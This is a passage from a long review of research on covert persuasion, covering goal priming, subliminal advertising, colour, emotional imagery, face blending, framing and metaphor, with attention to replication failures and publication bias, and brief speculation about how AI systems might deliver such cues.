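The same group, led by the psychologist Dolores Albarracín, has also argued in defence of priming that a prime works when it serves a goal the person already has. On this view, the word "win" influences people by reminding them of something they want, so it has little effect on people who don't want to win. In a 2009 study by William Hart and Albarracín, words about achievement improved problem-solving among people who valued achievement and worsened it among people who did not. This could explain why priming effects appear in some studies and not others, since the same word would help some participants and hinder others.

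The pooled data give some support to the idea that a prime's effect depends on how much people value the goal. When researchers did nothing to change how much people valued a goal, primes that named a behaviour or goal had an average effect of 0.38 SD. When people valued the goal less, either because researchers had reduced its appeal or because they had picked people who cared little about it, the average was −0.45 SD, but this came from only eight of the 862 effects. Making people value the goal more did not strengthen the effect, although the theory suggests it should.

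If the defence is right, it limits what a persuader could do. Reminding a thirsty person of a drink might sell the drink, but the same reminder would have no effect on someone who isn't thirsty, and a stray word could not give a voter a new political aim.

### Goal priming at work

The best remaining candidate for such an effect comes from workplaces. In 2009, Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham ran an experiment with about 80 employees of a fundraising call centre. Employees who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30 percent more money than those who did not. Shantz and Latham later repeated the experiment with 20 employees and with 44, and found the effect both times.

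These studies measured employees' work in real jobs, and the photograph served a goal that the employees presumably already had. In 2021, Latham and colleagues pooled eight effects from field studies and found an average of 0.68 SD. Shanks and Vadillo thought the selection of studies was haphazard, so they compiled their own list of 13 effects, covering 683 people, and found almost the same average, 0.64 SD.

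The researchers did not believe the uncorrected average, because the smallest studies had by far the largest effects. They applied two correction methods that had performed acceptably in simulations of similar data. One gave an average of 0.30 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The other gave −0.71 SD, which is implausible as a literal estimate but certainly doesn't support a positive effect.

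The uncorrected figure is also implausibly large. Shanks and Vadillo cite a meta-analysis of 384 effects in which openly setting people a goal had an average effect of 0.34 SD. A photograph of a runner is unlikely to work twice as well as telling people what to aim for. Psychologists have also put pictures of watching eyes near collection boxes and sinks to make people more generous or more likely to wash their hands. A large meta-analysis found no overall effect.

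Latham's team replied in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (Latham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which put the average effect in field studies at 0.67 SD, based on 11 effects and 534 people. They acknowledge that the studies are small and that, with so few field experiments, the possibility of publication bias is "self-evident". They argue that no company will hire extra staff to enlarge a psychology experiment, and that pooling makes up for small samples. Pooling reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for unpublished studies. They also report that an outside researcher found negligible bias in their earlier collection as a whole, though she did not examine the field studies separately.

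Schimmack examined the data from the updated meta-analysis and found that 78 percent of studies by Latham and his collaborators succeeded, compared with 24 percent of studies by other researchers. When he asked Latham about unpublished failures, Latham said there were none, "probably because I do pilot studies". Careful piloting could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why all three call-centre experiments passed the significance threshold by a similarly small margin. Schimmack calculates that this would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time.

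Later work by Guy Itzchakov and Latham suggests that the photograph may need to be combined with feedback on performance to have an effect. In four studies published in 2020, they tested primes with and without such feedback. By Schimmack's calculation, the primes without feedback had an average effect of 0.13 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The primes worked better when people also heard how they were doing. Feedback might well make a goal feel more pressing, but people notice it, so the larger effect isn't evidence that unnoticed cues work on their own.

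The largest field study on Shanks and Vadillo's list is the only political one. Lenoir and Matthews showed photographs to volunteers who were canvassing for a candidate for mayor, with just over 50 people in each group, and counted the addresses they visited. A picture of a runner had an effect of 0.27 SD, and a picture of a canvasser knocking on a door had an effect of 0.06 SD. Neither effect differs reliably from zero. Latham and colleagues left the study out because the canvassers were unpaid and because knocking on more doors does not necessarily win more votes.

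A decisive test would not be especially hard. Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD, nearly six times the average group size in the field studies. Few call centres could supply that many people, but a company with thousands of employees who use its AI assistant every day could show the photograph to half of them and compare the two groups' work.

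## Do subliminal messages change what people choose?

Most of the cues in the priming experiments were visible, so people had some chance of noticing and resisting them. A subliminal message would remove that chance. The idea that such messages work became famous through a 1957 demonstration in an American cinema that turned out to be a hoax.

According to the trade magazine B&T, the market researcher James Vicary called a press conference in New York on 12 September that year. He said that he had repeatedly flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" during a film, too fast for the audience to notice. According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, the messages supposedly appeared for a three-thousandth of a second each during a showing of *Picnic* in Fort Lee, New Jersey, and raised popcorn sales by about 58 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent.

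According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lawmakers ordered Vicary to repeat the demonstration in front of them, and several American states banned subliminal advertising. Researchers who tried to reproduce his result found no effect. Business Insider reports that when somebody visited the cinema in Fort Lee, the manager had never heard of Vicary or installed the projector, and the building was too small for the numbers in Vicary's report. Vicary confessed in 1962 that the experiment was "a gimmick", but Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* notes that the confession got far less attention than the original claim.

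### How to hide a picture

Flashing a picture briefly is often not enough to hide it, because the visual system keeps processing it after it leaves the screen. So researchers usually add a mask, a meaningless pattern shown just before or after the picture that interferes with that processing. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, showed random dots for 67 ms, a logo such as McDonald's for 17 ms, a blank screen for 50 ms and then more dots. An ordinary screen refreshes 60 times a second, so 17 ms is one refresh.

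Showing that nobody saw the logo is much harder. Researchers can ask people what they saw, but someone who caught a glimpse may not be confident enough to mention it. Researchers can also have people guess which of two pictures appeared and check whether the guesses are better than chance. This is more sensitive, but a short test can easily miss a weak ability to tell the pictures apart. *Regressive research* (2016), by David Shanks, who led the professor-priming replications, cites a review of 67 experiments on learning without awareness. None of the experiments found significant awareness on its own, but the pooled results showed that participants were slightly aware of what they were learning.

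Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, brought together 32 researchers to agree on better methods. They point out that experimenters have to make a stimulus weak enough to escape notice but strong enough to have a measurable effect. In most experiments that aim to hide all the stimuli, people consciously see some of them. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, replied that researchers would still disagree even if everyone adopted the recommendations, because they disagree about what consciousness is.

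### The trouble with picking out unaware people

When some participants turn out to have seen the stimulus, many researchers drop them and analyse the rest. This can make it look as if there was an unconscious effect when there was none.

Suppose an awareness test has 50 flashes, and after each one the person says which of two logos appeared. Someone who glimpses enough to be right 55 percent of the time will still get 25 or fewer right in more than a quarter of such tests. The researchers will then count that person as unaware, but the glimpses will still have their effect on the other task, because bad luck on the awareness test doesn't carry over.

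Statisticians call this regression to the mean: people with an extreme score on one measure tend to score closer to average on another. Shanks illustrated it with 200 simulated participants, who had an average priming effect of about 100 ms. Among those who scored zero or below on awareness, the average effect was still 64 ms. Selecting participants this way would leave such an effect for purely statistical reasons, but a researcher might take it as strong evidence of unconscious influence.

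Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin argued in 2021 that Shanks had overestimated this bias. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends Shanks's criticism. The dispute is mostly about how large the bias is. The safest course is to distrust any subliminal effect that appears only after researchers have removed the people who noticed the message.

### The older advertising experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 effects from nine articles. Later writers quote its result as a correlation of 0.059 between subliminal advertising and choice. If two brands were equally popular overall, a correlation of that size would mean that about 53 in 100 people who received the hidden message chose the advertised brand, compared with 47 in 100 of those who didn't receive it.

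Across all 23 effects, the average was 0.0045 SD, or about two extra buyers in 1,000, which chance could easily explain. Trappey got the figure of six extra buyers in every 100, an effect most advertisers would welcome, only after removing two results because they differed too much from the others. Both came from a 1987 study of sexual images hidden in advertisements, and both were strongly negative, so removing them was bound to raise the average.

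The average of all 23 effects may be slightly too low. In Trappey's table, one result from 1985 is marked as significant support for subliminal advertising but entered as −0.29 SD. If the minus sign is a mistake, the average is about 0.06 SD, or three extra buyers in 100.

None of these figures is very reliable. Fourteen of the 23 effects concern which advertisement people preferred or what they said they would buy. Ten come from one study of 106 people, so the total of 3,565 participants probably counts many of those people several times. Trappey also left out a 1959 experiment on live television because its report lacked the necessary statistics.

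### Thirsty people and iced tea

Interest revived when psychologists looked for conditions in which hidden messages might work. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, suspected that a drink brand would influence only people who were already thirsty. While participants did a visual task, the screen flashed either "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, or the meaningless string "Npeic Tol". The text appeared 25 times, for 23 ms each time. Participants then made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and a well-known mineral water.

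Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice if they had been shown the brand name, but not if they had been shown the meaningless string. In a second experiment, the researchers gave half the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty, and again the brand name influenced only thirsty people.

This doesn't quite show that the message was invisible. Karremans and colleagues checked visibility by asking a separate group to report the flashed word. In *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009) object that some people in other studies could detect words shown for 17 ms. They ran a stricter experiment with tired people and dextrose pills, which Germans take to help them concentrate.

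The 61 participants in the analysis played a computer game in which a small figure jumped over campfires to collect banknotes. Every few seconds, one of two invented dextrose logos appeared for 10 ms, followed by a mask. During breaks, players could take pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. The more tired they were, the more pills they ate from the bowl with the flashed logo, while tiredness made no difference to how many they ate from the other. Afterwards, in a guessing test of 50 flashes, the players as a group could not tell the logos apart.

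This is better evidence than an imaginary choice, because the researchers counted real pills and tested each player's awareness. But the sample was small, and the researchers measured tiredness instead of manipulating it. The conditions were also close to ideal for an advertiser, because both brands were new, the pills were free, and the bowls stood beside the screen.

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed smiling faces instead of brands. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a beverage, but their reported mood did not change.

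Later experiments found limits to the brand effect. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found it among thirsty people in a simulated shop, but it disappeared when they added a 15-minute delay between the flashes and the choice. Most advertisements reach people much longer than 15 minutes before they buy anything. Flashing a brand's name also does little to influence people who already buy that brand out of habit.

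Subliminal advertising also had less effect on the participants whom Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues warned about it beforehand in *Warning* (2013). In one of the experiments, as described by the British Psychological Society, 173 students chose between 7-Up and Nestea after 17 ms flashes. People can apparently resist a message they can't see, perhaps by thinking harder about which drink they want.

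The effect may not exist even under ideal conditions. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, presented at a 2024 conference, reports two attempts to reproduce it. The first, with 230 people, found some hints that a flashed brand affected choice. The second tested 146 people in what should have been the most favourable condition, after making them as thirsty as possible, and found no effect.

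If half of those 146 people received the brand name, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to about 73 percent in the share choosing it, but could easily have missed a rise of six points. Detecting a rise that small reliably would take about 1,100 people in each group, far more than any of these studies had.

At most, this evidence suggests that a subliminal message can make someone who already wants a type of product slightly more likely to choose a particular one from several similar options within minutes. Even that effect is doubtful, and none of the evidence here suggests that a subliminal message can create a desire or change a settled opinion.

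### A month of hidden messages

Subliminal messages might need weeks of repetition, rather than a single session, to have an effect. Makers of self-help audiotapes promised such a gradual effect from spoken messages that listeners could not consciously hear beneath music or other sounds. One company sold tapes titled "Divorce—Yes" and "Divorce—No", and a National Academies chapter on self-help tapes lists a wide range of uses, including astral projection and better bowling.

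In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave commercial tapes to 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. They swapped some of the labels, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect. Participants tended to improve on both measures, whichever tape they had. More than a third believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

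In *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1992), Merikle and Skanes tested weight-loss tapes on overweight women who believed such tapes might work. One group used the real tapes, another used placebo tapes and a third used none. The researchers weighed the women weekly for five weeks and found no evidence that the hidden messages helped.

These results count against the idea that subliminal messages work when they serve an existing goal. The listeners had a goal that matched the messages and listened for weeks, but the only effects came from their expectations. Sound may work differently from pictures, and the messages may have been too faint for the brain to process, though that is a risk with any message faint enough to escape notice.

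### Would better technology help?

An AI system with access to someone's screen could adjust the brightness, position and length of a flash until it was just below what that person could see. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) did much the same by simpler means in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, using a gaming monitor that redraws the picture 120 times a second. This let them adjust the display time in steps of about 8 ms.

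The researchers first trained people to "take" some symbols by pressing a key and to "pass" on others by doing nothing. Each symbol led to a picture of an ice cream that either earned or lost a point. After 400 trials, people almost always responded correctly. The researchers then changed which ice creams were valuable, so the correct response sometimes went against the habit. They tested people with the symbols in plain view and with very faint symbols shown between two masks. The table gives the share of correct responses among the 75 people in the final analysis.

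| Correct response | Trained habit | Symbol visible | Symbol hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Take | Pass | 54% | 44% |
| Pass | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| Pass | Take | 67% | 56% |

People did far better when their habit matched the correct response, as long as the symbols were visible. When the symbols were hidden, the habit made almost no difference, and people tended to pass. If a hidden cue can't trigger a response that someone has just practised about a hundred times, it seems unlikely to trigger a purchase through a looser association.

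Even with timing set for each person, people saw the symbols in 19 percent of the trials meant to hide them, and the researchers excluded 18 people who saw them too often. Such exclusions tend to create false evidence of unconscious effects, so they are unlikely to explain why this experiment found none.

A faster screen allows a shorter flash, but a shorter flash is also weaker, so it doesn't solve the problem that Stockart and colleagues describe. A headset could control the lighting and the distance to the picture, and one with eye tracking could put the flash exactly where the wearer was looking. But this would mostly recreate laboratory conditions, under which the effects are small or absent. A persuader could avoid the timing problem by subtly altering an image that stays on the screen, but an optimiser would first have to find an alteration that worked.

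Of the limits on subliminal messages, technology could most plausibly remove the delay between the message and the choice. Muscarella and colleagues found that a barely visible McDonald's logo still made people quicker to recognise the word "McDonald's" five seconds later, but its effect on associated words such as "hamburger" was reliable only at about a third of a second. A food-delivery app could flash a logo just before a hungry person chose a restaurant, and it might even have data on when that person usually gets hungry.

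But the app could also show the logo openly, for any length of time. In *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (August 2026), Schimmack argued that an AI negotiating agent has little need for hidden messages if it can flatter someone, create urgency or choose which facts to mention. Hidden messages could also be exposed, because anyone who records the screen can check the recording frame by frame. Bermeitinger and colleagues mention that a newspaper in Australia, where subliminal advertising is illegal, reported on brand logos that had appeared for 40 ms.

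## How much do colour, imagery and wording move choices?

A visible logo, colour or slogan can easily bring its associations to mind. Advertisers use many such cues, and people respond to their adverts. But a visible cue usually conveys information too, so it is hard to tell how much of the response comes from the associations.

If a shop sells more shoes with red price tags than with white ones, the colour may have triggered an involuntary response in shoppers. But many shops print sale prices in red, so shoppers may instead have inferred that the shoes were discounted, which is reasonable even if the shop is cheating. Shoppers can defend themselves against a wrong inference by looking up last week's price, whereas people in the conditioning experiments couldn't fully suppress a learned liking when they tried.

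### What colours bring to mind

People in different countries largely agree about which emotions go with which colours. *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations* (Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 4,598 people in 30 countries. Participants saw 12 colour words, such as "red", in their own language, and for each word they picked as many of 20 emotions as they liked, about three on average. The researchers calculated how often people in each country linked each colour with each emotion. Each country's 240 figures had an average correlation of 0.88 with those for the whole sample. Countries that were close together or spoke related languages agreed even more.

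These comparisons are between averages, and individuals agree much less. If 40 percent of people in both Norway and Nigeria linked red with anger, the two countries would match perfectly, even though most people in each had not made the link.

People don't need to see a colour to make these associations. *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?* (Jonauskaite, Parraga and colleagues, 2020) compared 54 people given patches of colour with 78 people given colour words. The two groups' emotion associations correlated at 0.82, with purple as the one clear exception. *Do we feel colours?* (Jonauskaite and Mohr, 2025) cites similar agreement between sighted people and people blind from birth. So the associations must be at least partly knowledge about colours, which people could have learned from language and custom.

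Jonauskaite and Mohr reviewed 132 articles published between 1895 and 2022, with 42,266 participants from 64 countries. Among studies that matched colours with particular emotions, 90 percent of those that included yellow linked it with joy, and 73 percent of those that included red linked it with anger. But studies also linked red with love, and happiness with eight different colours. The few studies that tested whether colours change what people feel were inconclusive. *The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings* (Al-rasheed, Mohr and colleagues, April 2026) still described the evidence for such effects as limited.

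An association this consistent can still have no effect on a choice. Someone who would match grey with sadness in a survey can look at a grey sofa without feeling sad, and buy it because it goes with the carpet. Even when a colour stirs a feeling, the persuader can't be sure which one. Jonauskaite and Mohr describe an experiment in which people liked red less after seeing red things such as blood, and more after seeing red things such as berries. A persuader who wants red to suggest love rather than anger therefore has to supply a romantic setting, and the setting may have more effect than the colour. Rivals can also copy a colour, so any advantage may not last.

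### Red, romance and test scores

The boldest claims about colour concern red. In Elliot and Niesta's *Romantic red* (2008), men rated photographs of women as more attractive when the photograph had a red background or the woman wore red. The men seemed unaware that the colour had affected them. That would make red a visible stimulus with an unnoticed effect, which is one form of covert persuasion.

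The five experiments involved only 150 men, with around 15 in each group, and the average effect was about 0.8 SD. Because the groups were so small, these first estimates were likely to be too high. In *Color and psychological functioning* (2015), Elliot himself wrote that research on colour had long suffered from small samples, poor control of the exact shade and experimenters who knew which colour a participant had seen, though more recent work had fixed some of these problems.

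Two sceptics, Gabrielle Lehmann and Robert Calin-Jageman, then repeated the work with the original materials and a preregistered plan. Calin-Jageman told Discover that they went to "heroic lengths" to match the original experiments, including consulting Elliot about the shades of red. Red raised 242 men's ratings of women by 0.09 SD and lowered 360 women's ratings of men by the same amount, but neither result differs reliably from zero.

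Lehmann, Elliot and Calin-Jageman then pooled the evidence on red and attractiveness in a 2018 meta-analysis. metadat's *The Effect of Red on Perceived Attractiveness*, which documents their data, gives an average effect of 0.26 SD for men rating women (2,961 participants) and 0.13 SD for women rating men (2,739 participants). The evidence that these figures were too high was clear for women's ratings and mixed for men's. Effects may also have shrunk over time, and the effect on women's ratings may be smaller in preregistered studies.

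*A Demonstration of the Collaborative Replication and Education Project* (Wagge, Baciu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best preregistered evidence on women. It combines nine student replications, with 640 participants in all, of an experiment in which women rated a man's photograph with a red or grey background. In the original experiment, 33 women rated the man 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale when the background was red. In the replications, women who saw red rated him 0.07 points lower, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.16 points.

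Pustejovsky and Joshi (2023), in *Cluster-Bootstrapping a meta-analytic selection model*, used the pooled data to demonstrate a correction for selective reporting, which lowered the average across all 81 effects from 0.21 to 0.13 SD. The correction is uncertain, and the true average could be close to zero. At least one result in the collection is hard to believe, an effect of 1.92 SD in an experiment with 54 men who saw women in red or white clothing.

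The collaborators never agreed on what their result meant. According to Discover, Calin-Jageman and Lehmann concluded that the effect is "small, potentially even nonexistent", while Elliot blamed the quality of the studies in the collection. His criticism is fair for many of them, including some that controlled colour badly. According to the metadat documentation, the effect among men may be largest with the original shade of red, which supports him a little. But the preregistered replications that controlled colour most carefully are among those that found no effect. *Revisiting the Red Effect on Attractiveness and Sexual Receptivity*, by Peperkoorn, Roberts and Pollet, reports three further experiments that also failed to support the idea.

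If red clothing has a small effect, it may come from inference. A man may take a red dress as a sign that the woman is looking for a partner, or that she has dressed up for the evening. A coloured background gives him no such information, so it is the better test of pure association.

Research on red and test scores followed the same pattern. In experiments published in 2007, Elliot and colleagues showed people a little red before or during a test. In one, the only red was the participant's number, less than two centimetres high, in the corner of each page. The researchers proposed that red reminds people of failure and danger, so they become cautious and do worse. In the three experiments with reasoning tests, which had between 30 and 57 participants, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 standard deviations.

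Gnambs (2020), in *Limited evidence for the effect of red color on cognitive performance*, pooled 38 samples and found that people scored an average of 0.13 SD lower on tests when exposed to the colour red. Anagram and general-knowledge scores hardly changed. Reasoning scores fell by 0.34 SD, but that average had shrunk from 0.86 SD in the earliest studies as more results came in. After correcting for publication bias, Gnambs found no reliable effect on any kind of test. One of the largest studies tested 421 people on anagrams and found a difference of 0.04 SD.

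### Emotional pictures and film

Pictures and music can convey much more emotion than a coloured border. The political scientist Ted Brader tested their effect in political advertisements by changing them while keeping the script the same. In his study, published in 2005, 286 people in Massachusetts watched a news programme with an advertisement for one of two real candidates in the 1998 Democratic primary for governor. Some saw a hopeful message with cheerful music and bright pictures of children, and some saw a worrying message about crime with tense music and grainy pictures of violence. Others heard the same scripts with blander sound and pictures.

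The cheerful version made people more interested in the campaign and more likely to stick with the candidate they already preferred. The frightening version made people more willing to reconsider, and it moved some of them towards the candidate who had paid for it. This is good evidence that emotional music and pictures can matter when the candidates are not well known. It doesn't isolate the effect of association, because the music and pictures changed together. Tense music contains no information about crime in Massachusetts, but a picture of a crime scene may lead viewers to believe that crime is worse than they had thought.

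Details such as music and pictures also cannot have a larger effect than the whole advertisement, which usually has a small one. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Professional campaign staff had chosen the music and pictures, presumably to make the advertisements as effective as possible. However, the candidates were very familiar, so the effects might well be larger in a primary like the one Brader studied.

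Video seems to persuade people only slightly better than a written account of it. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using 72 persuasive clips and 7,609 Americans. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had really happened if they had watched it, but video had only a small advantage over text in changing their attitudes or what they intended to do. The gap between video and transcript was no bigger than the gap between the transcript and no message.

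People believe video more than text mostly because video is better evidence. Film of a politician taking a bribe is stronger proof than a paragraph describing it, and people are right to treat it that way unless the film is fake. Wittenberg told MIT News that understanding how people respond to political video was a necessary first step in combating deepfakes, which are convincing forged recordings. A deepfake can mislead even someone who has no emotional response to it, because it gives the viewer false evidence.

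The strongest evidence that emotional pictures affect choices comes from cigarette packets. In a 2016 trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues put warnings on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Some smokers got text warnings on the side of the packet, and others got graphic pictures of the harms on the front and back. Forty percent of the picture group tried to quit during the trial, compared with 34 percent of the text group. At the end, 5.7 percent of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8 percent of the text group.

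Those are real changes in an important choice, and they came from pictures most people find unpleasant. The smokers saw the warnings every time they took out a packet, so the pictures had far more chances to work than an advertisement does. They also reported thinking more about the harms of smoking and talking more about quitting, so the pictures did not bypass their judgment. The pictures probably worked partly by disgusting people and partly by making a known danger hard to ignore. Many smokers already want to quit, so the pictures helped them do something they had reasons to do.

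### A candidate with the voter's own face

In 2008, Jeremy Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues described a more worrying use of pictures. They used software to blend a photograph of each voter's face into a candidate's portrait, with the voter's face making up roughly 35 to 40 percent of the result. Few people would recognise themselves in such a picture, but the candidate looks a little more like them.

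In one experiment, a national sample judged photos of George W. Bush and John Kerry a week before the 2004 presidential election, with one candidate's face blended with the participant's own. Strong partisans were unaffected, but independents and weak partisans leaned towards the candidate who shared their features. In another, people judged the two candidates for governor of Florida, whom most of them did not know, and clearly preferred the one blended with their own face. They did not notice the blending. In a third, with possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election, party and policy mattered much more than facial similarity, which had a significant effect only for unfamiliar candidates.

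Blending a voter's face into a candidate's portrait is the best example in this area of an influence that works by association and gives the voter almost no information. A candidate's natural resemblance to the voter might be weak evidence of a shared background, but a blended portrait makes even that evidence false. The technique is also covert, and it relies on personal data, as a system exploiting individual associations would have to. Ordinary image software can now produce a blended portrait in seconds from a profile picture.

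Still, the evidence comes mainly from one team, and the experiments measured opinions just after people saw the portraits. Voters in a real campaign also see the candidate's unaltered face on television and posters, so a blended version might have less effect. A large preregistered replication with unfamiliar candidates would be cheap and worth running, especially if it measured real votes or donations.

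### An AI agent and a polar bear

An AI agent can adjust its words and pictures to a particular person. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a simple version of this in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (2025), with 344 previous charity donors in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Participants chatted for three minutes with an agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that asked them to support an invented wildlife charity. The agent was optimistic with half of them and pessimistic with the other half.

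Before the chat, a third of the participants saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear and her two cubs in peaceful surroundings. Another third saw the bears in distress, and the rest saw no picture. In an earlier check with 50 other people, the happy picture scored 8.8 out of 9 for pleasantness and the sad one 1.7, so the pictures did convey different emotions.

After the chat, participants received an imaginary €10 and decided how much to donate. Those who had talked to the optimistic agent gave €5.42 on average, compared with €4.82 for the pessimistic one. The difference is 0.17 SD and could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from the optimistic agent slightly reducing donations to it raising them by almost €1.40, so the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to matter to a charity.

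If anything, the pictures seem to have reduced donations. People who saw either picture gave about €1 less than people who saw none, and those who saw the distressed bears gave the least. Genç and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt manipulated, or found a polar bear too obvious a choice. People without a picture may also have imagined something more moving. I would not rely much on this result, because the difference disappeared when participants had another €10 to divide between the invented charity and one they already liked.

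The optimistic agent made people trust it more and feel closer to it, but it didn't clearly raise donations. People who thought the agent was more competent gave more, but that doesn't show that seeming competent can raise donations. Someone who already cared about wildlife might both give generously and think well of an agent that raised money for it.

The effects could be stronger under other conditions. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken, the chats were short, and nobody gave away real money. The agent also kept the same attitude throughout instead of learning what moved each person. But the result is a reason not to assume that combining emotional pictures with an emotional tone will make an agent more persuasive.

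### Gains and losses

Of colour, imagery and wording, wording has the largest well-replicated effect on choice. Framing means describing the same option or issue in different words or images so that people judge it differently. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option.

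Another 155 students read about the same programmes, with the same outcomes described in terms of deaths instead of survivors. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option.

The Many Labs project, whose banknote experiment found no effect, repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people. The effect of wording was about 0.60 SD, a little over half the original size. That corresponds to a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the two wordings, far larger than any reliable effect of colour.

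The simplest explanation is that "saved" has good associations and "die" has bad ones, so people are drawn to a certain rescue and recoil from certain deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point set by the wording, and take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. People don't choose this response either, but it requires them to understand the options, while reacting to a word's associations does not.

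Some of the effect may come from reasonable inference. David Mandel (2014) noticed that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Read that way, the certain option is better in the first version, where at least 200 people are saved, and worse in the second, where at least 400 die. In Mandel's experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording specified exactly 200 or exactly 400. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found framing effects, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the effect.

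A speaker's choice of words can carry information even when the numbers are exact. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) found that people were more likely to call a glass "half full" if it had been empty before, and "half empty" if it had been full. Listeners who hear "half full" can therefore reasonably guess that water has been added. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon mentions a 90 percent survival rate may infer from the wording that the surgeon recommends the operation. An AI system could exploit this kind of inference by using words that imply a recommendation it has no grounds for. The patient would then be misled by trusting the wording, and hearing the surgeon's actual opinion could correct the mistake.

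The disease problem is also unusually favourable to framing, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average, the reader has no previous opinion about them, and nothing is at stake. Effects are much smaller when a message recommends one course of action and describes either the benefits of following it or the disadvantages of ignoring it. Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen (2007) pooled 93 studies of such messages about preventing disease and found a difference between the two kinds equivalent to about 0.06 SD. This framing differs from a choice between a gamble and a certainty, but it is closer to what most persuaders do.

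Political opponents also offer competing descriptions. James Druckman (2004) found that framing effects largely disappeared when people also read the options described the other way. Someone who asks a single AI assistant and reads only its answer lacks this protection. They could ask the assistant to restate the options in terms of losses, but they would first have to realise that the wording mattered.

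### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

A metaphor can suggest a way of thinking about a problem. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report described crime as a beast preying on the city for some readers and as a virus infecting the city for others, but gave both groups the same statistics. People who read about a beast were more likely to propose tougher policing and punishment for Addison, by roughly 18 percentage points in the first experiment. When participants explained their answers, only about 3 percent mentioned the metaphor, and nearly all the others pointed to the statistics.

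Changing one word shifted a political opinion, and readers gave the wrong reason for it, which seems useful for covert persuasion, but the word's associations alone did not produce the effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, and this had no effect. If the metaphor works, it seems to do so by helping readers organise the facts in the report. People who think of crime as an infection may look for its source, as they would with a real disease.

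Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found that the choice of metaphor, beast or virus, had no effect. They added a version of the report with no metaphor and removed other figurative language that might have reinforced either one. In two of the experiments they also asked people's opinions before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

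Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded with new experiments in 2015. They argued that public opinion about the possible remedies had changed since their first study, so the old way of sorting answers no longer worked well. They again found an effect with revised measures. Both sides may be partly right, because a small effect could easily appear with one set of answers and vanish with another. An earlier meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard (2002) found metaphorical messages slightly more persuasive than literal ones, by about 0.14 SD. An effect of that size is much more plausible for a typical metaphor than an 18-point swing.

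### Voting and being a voter

Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2011) reported that an even smaller change in wording could raise election turnout. Just before an election, they gave people a short survey about voting. Some answered questions such as how important it was to them "to be a voter", while others answered the same questions worded with "to vote". They reasoned that the noun offers people an identity they want, and that people vote to claim it.

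The researchers measured actual turnout by checking official voting records. In California in 2008, turnout was 95.5 percent in the noun group and 81.8 percent in the verb group, a difference of only about six voters in an experiment with 88 people. In New Jersey in 2009, with 214 people, turnout was 89.9 percent in the noun group and 79.0 percent in the verb group. Campaigns would be very pleased with a gain of even one or two percentage points from a telephone call.

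Alan Gerber and colleagues (2016) repeated the survey by telephone with several thousand voters before primary elections in 2014. The difference in effect between the noun and verb versions was about zero. They also tested a much shorter, ordinary reminder to vote, and estimated that it was more effective than either version of the survey.

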